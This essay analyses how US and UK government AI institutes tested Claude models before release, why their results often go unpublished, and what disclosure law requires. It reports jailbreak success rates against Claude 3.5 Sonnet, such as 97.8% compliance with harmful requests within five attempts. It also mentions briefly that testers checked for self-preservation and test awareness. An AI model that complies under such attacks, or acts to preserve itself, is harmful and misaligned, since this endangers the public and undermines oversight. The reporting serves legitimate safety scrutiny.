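Apollo Research advised against deploying an early snapshot of Opus 4. *Notes on Claude 4 System Card*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes part of Anthropic's response. Anthropic objected that most of Apollo's tests told the model to pursue a goal "at any cost", and that artificial details, such as a company called "SocialMedia Co.", made the absolute level of risk uncertain. Readers can judge that response, but they cannot judge any similar exchange with the US or UK government institutes, because that testing is unpublished.

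Judging by their 2024 report, the institutes set no pass mark, so neither could have passed a model in the usual sense. A full report on Opus 4 would probably have described what the model could do and how well its safeguards worked, without a verdict on whether Anthropic should release it.

The institutes may never have taken a position on the ASL determinations, because ASLs are Anthropic's own categories and a tester can supply scores without endorsing the category a company chooses. Anthropic "drew on" the institutes' analysis for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but it could have considered their advice and still decided against it. With Opus 4, an institute could have thought ASL-3 unnecessary or doubted that it was enough.

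Treating an omission as evidence about access is risky. Stein-Perlman had inferred from Anthropic's silence that UK AISI had only shallow access to the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The same reasoning applied to the Claude 4 card would suggest that the institutes had only ordinary access and did not test the safeguards. Anthropic's September 2025 account of the safeguard tests shows that this inference would have been wrong about the safeguards and probably about the access. The depth of access to Claude 3.7 Sonnet remains unknown.

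The only clue about Sonnet 4 is ambiguous. Anthropic's answer to Stanford CRFM refers to early access to "Claude 4", which could mean both models in that family or only Opus 4.

### The 2024 report reduced to a sentence

The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet shows how much a short statement can leave out, because both a statement and a full report exist for its testing. In its October 2024 card, Anthropic mentioned the "joint pre-deployment testing of the new Claude 3.5 Sonnet model" by the two institutes. Seven months later, Anthropic used almost the same sentence for Opus 4, with a new model name and the British institute's new name.

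For Opus 4, Anthropic also listed the subjects of the tests. If it had done the same in 2024, the passage might have read roughly like this:

*The US and UK institutes jointly tested the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. They conducted independent assessments of its biological, cyber and autonomous capabilities.*

This describes the capability tests fairly, but it no longer mentions the finding on safeguards. A reader could not tell from it that the institutes had tested the safeguards, because safeguards are not among the domains in Anthropic's policy.

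The missing finding was serious. UK AISI reused an attack prompt it had developed against the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without adapting it to the upgraded model. On harmful requests from the public HarmBench set, the upgraded model complied 77.8% of the time on a single attempt. When US AISI and UK AISI counted a request as successful if any of five attempts worked, the figure was 97.8%.

UK AISI counted an answer as complying if it gave relevant help, without checking whether the details were accurate. But the attack only lowered the model's score on a set of difficult science questions from 60.6% to 60.1%, so it did not seem to make the model less capable. A second attack, aimed at agents that use software tools, raised compliance with harmful tasks from 12.9% to 84.4%.

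US AISI scored the answers to harmful requests from 1 (no help) to 5 (exceptional help). Without an attack, 98% of the answers got a 1. Under each of the four attacks in its detailed breakdown, at least half got a 4 or a 5.

In the October card, Anthropic reported that the upgraded model correctly refused 89.2% of the toxic requests in one dataset, down from 96.4% for the original. It also wrote that its safety teams had found slightly lower overall harm rates than before, but that the model struggled with requests framed as fiction or role-play. A careful reader might have suspected a weakness from these results, but could not have known that an old attack would work on nearly every request within five attempts.

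The short version also leaves out reassuring results, such as the finding that the upgraded model did not outperform existing public models on the American cyber tests. A similar result for Opus 4 would have been omitted too.

An outsider cannot conclude from Anthropic's sentence about Opus 4 that the institutes found no serious weaknesses in 2025, because Anthropic used nearly the same words in 2024, when the institutes had found some. The 2024 sentence did not mislead anyone, since the institutes supplied the details four weeks after the release, and the sentence about Opus 4 is no less accurate.

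### How much the missing reports reveal

Some readers may take the absence of a report as a sign that the institutes found something worrying. The strength of that sign depends on how often the institutes publish when they find nothing serious. The numbers in this example are invented to show the reasoning and do not estimate what happened with either model.

Suppose that 10% of pre-deployment tests produce a serious concern, meaning one that an institute thinks should delay a release or change its safeguards. Bayes' rule gives the probability of such a concern once an outsider knows that no report has appeared:

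*P(concern | no report) = P(no report | concern) × P(concern) ÷ P(no report)*

The table applies the rule to 1,000 imaginary tests, first where silence is routine and then where publication is normal.

| | Silence is routine | Publication is normal |
|---|---|---|
| Tests with a serious concern | 100 | 100 |
| Of these, no report | 80 (80%) | 50 (50%) |
| Tests without a serious concern | 900 | 900 |
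| Of these, no report | 810 (90%) | 90 (10%) |
| Share of unreported tests with a serious concern | 80 of 890, about 9% | 50 of 140, about 36% |

If institutes usually publish nothing, a missing report slightly lowers the probability of a serious concern, from 10% to 9%, because the example assumes that an institute with such a concern is a little more likely to warn the public. A missing report more than triples the original 10% if institutes normally publish their results.

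Where silence is routine, a missing report is weak evidence of a dangerous result, even if governments are more likely to keep quiet about one. If every serious concern went unreported, the unreported tests would include all 100 of those cases and 810 harmless ones, so the probability of a serious concern would rise only to 11%. The starting assumption matters far more. If 30% of tests produced a serious concern, the probability after silence would be about 28% with the other original figures, but nearly all of that would come from the assumption, not the missing report.

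An outsider who thinks the two settings equally likely can add the columns together, which gives 1,030 unreported tests. Of these, 130 (about 13%) involve a serious concern, while 890 (about 86%) come from the setting where the institutes do not usually publish. A missing report is therefore much better evidence that the institutes do not usually publish than that they found something serious.

The record mostly fits a pattern in which the institutes routinely leave test results unpublished. Their two joint reports in late 2024 briefly made it plausible that publication was the norm, so the missing report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet could reasonably have looked suspicious at first. After the institutes also published nothing on OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, an informed reader should have largely expected no report on Opus 4. Its absence therefore gives little reason to suspect a hidden problem with Opus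 4, though it shouldn't increase confidence in the model either.

### What outside assessors made of the passages

Several organisations that grade AI companies on their safety work or openness have had to decide how to treat tests whose results are unpublished. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute reviewed the Claude 4 system card for its AI Safety Index. It credited Anthropic with describing its own tests in biology, cyber and AI research in great detail, but counted only two pages of external evaluations in the 122-page document. One of those pages also contains Anthropic's Cybench scores.

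| Model | Length of card | Pages on external evaluations | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | 122 | 2 | 1.6% |
| OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini | 31.5 | 5 | 16% |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17 | 0.5 | 3% |

Page counts are a crude measure. Anthropic's share is low partly because it wrote so much about its own tests, and OpenAI's five pages did not include the institutes' results either. The reviewers' notes are more informative. The reviewers credit Apollo Research by name for its outside testing of Opus 4's alignment, but they do not mention the institutes in their notes on biology, cyber and AI research, which correspond closely to the subjects the institutes tested. The card contained no government method or score for them to record.

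The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025) argued that companies had abandoned earlier voluntary commitments. It called for legally binding oversight and for third parties to validate companies' risk assessments. The government tests may have validated Anthropic's assessments in private, but the index's readers could not tell. Reporting on those tests was thin, but Anthropic still ranked first in the July 2026 index, with an overall grade of C+, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

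By November 2025, the assessors had more to work with. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) could fill in a short form about UK AISI's tests:

- **Access:** an early snapshot of the model.
- **Scope:** threats from misalignment, such as a model acting to preserve itself or noticing that it is being tested.
- **Validation:** changes to key features of the test environment, to see which ones affected the model's behaviour.

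For Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4, an assessor could fill in only the scope. The same document quotes Anthropic's general statement that external evaluators reach its models through an API (a software interface), with settings that prevent Anthropic from storing the content. That statement does not show whether the evaluators had a helpful-only version.

Stanford CRFM asked a narrower question: whether Anthropic discloses who gets special access to its models and roughly how many users that includes. It gave Anthropic no point because the company named the two institutes but would not give figures for its early-access customers. Anthropic objected that it was "not clear" what the number of these customers showed about its responsibility. The objection has some force, since a developer could earn the point without disclosing any findings. In Stanford's example of a full answer, the developer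 lists how many academics and government bodies have access.

Databases have a similar limitation. The AI Agent Index's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024-10-22)* names the institutes in the field for who did the testing, in its section on publicly reported red teaming and comparable audits. A published report of those 2024 tests supports the entry. An entry for Opus 4 could give the same two names supported only by the card, and a user who compared only that field would not see the difference.

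### Whether private testing is enough

A defender of unpublished tests could reply that their main purpose is to make models safer, which does not require publishing the results. NIST wrote in 2024 that the institutes' safeguard tests were meant to help developers better protect their systems, and Anthropic's later redesign of its safeguards shows that such tests can do so.

This is a good argument for testing models even when nobody will publish the results. It is a weaker argument that outsiders don't need those results, because private testing does not always lead to a fix. For example, the attack that UK AISI reused had worked on 98.7% of the HarmBench requests on a single attempt against the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The upgraded model, released four months later, resisted the attack more often on a single attempt but complied with nearly as many requests when the attacker had five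 attempts.

The other known attacks gave mixed results. US AISI and UK AISI reported that one succeeded on 60.7% of requests within five attempts against the upgraded model, up from 35.7% against the original. Another's success rate within 20 attempts fell from 53% to 19%. UK AISI did not say whether it had told Anthropic about its own attack before the upgrade, so the company may not have had a chance to fix that weakness. Readers could see where the safeguards had and had not improved because the institutes published scores for both models.

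Outsiders know from Anthropic that government testing improved some safeguards for the 2025 models, but they cannot measure the improvement or tell which weaknesses remained. Private access also does not rule out public criticism, as when Anthropic published METR's review with its own sabotage report on Opus 4.

### What California requires developers to disclose

California passed a law on frontier AI, known as SB 53, in September 2025, after Anthropic had released both models. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an unofficial copy in a database of AI laws, includes the rule on outside testers. It applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, counting their affiliates, and to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. By the time such a developer releases a new model, it must publish summaries of four things:

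- its assessments of catastrophic risk under its own safety framework
- the results of those assessments
- "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved"
- other steps it took under the framework

The developer can include all of this in a system card. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* paraphrases the third item as the "role" of any third-party evaluators, which sounds a little broader than the "extent" of their involvement. Anthropic's passage on Opus 4 would probably be enough under either wording, because it names the institutes and the subjects they tested, and describes their work as independent assessments that complement Anthropic's own.

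The law covers an outside tester's results only if they fall under the second item, which requires the developer to summarise the results of assessments "conducted pursuant to" its framework. If a government test is part of such an assessment, the developer arguably has to include the test's findings in its summary. If the test is a separate exercise that the developer takes into account, the developer may have to disclose only that it happened. Even if the findings are covered, the developer could summarise the combined result without saying what each tester found. The law's definitions do not explain what counts as a third-party evaluator, and its disclosure rules do not require the evaluator to publish anything.

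Other provisions of the law give outsiders some protection. A developer may not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. If the institutes had warned of a serious risk, Anthropic could not safely write that they had found none. It is less clear whether a card that mentioned the tests but left out the warning would be misleading.

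The rule on redactions has a similar gap. A developer can remove material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it has to describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. It also has to keep the unredacted version for five years. If the law does not require a developer to include an outside tester's results, leaving them out is not a redaction, and the developer does not have to explain the omission.

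Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) criticises the law for relying on what companies choose to report. The advocacy group quotes an expert report commissioned by California's governor, which warned that "transparency alone is insufficient" and compared the problem to the tobacco industry's distortion of evidence. The group argues that without strong third-party verification, the state will probably be able to enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases.

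The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 53* describes amendments to the bill that would have required annual third-party audits from 2030 to check whether developers were following their own safety protocols. The legislature left this requirement out of the final law. An auditor could have checked whether Anthropic took account of the institutes' findings, as its own policy required when it had any, but the audit would not have made a government's test results public.
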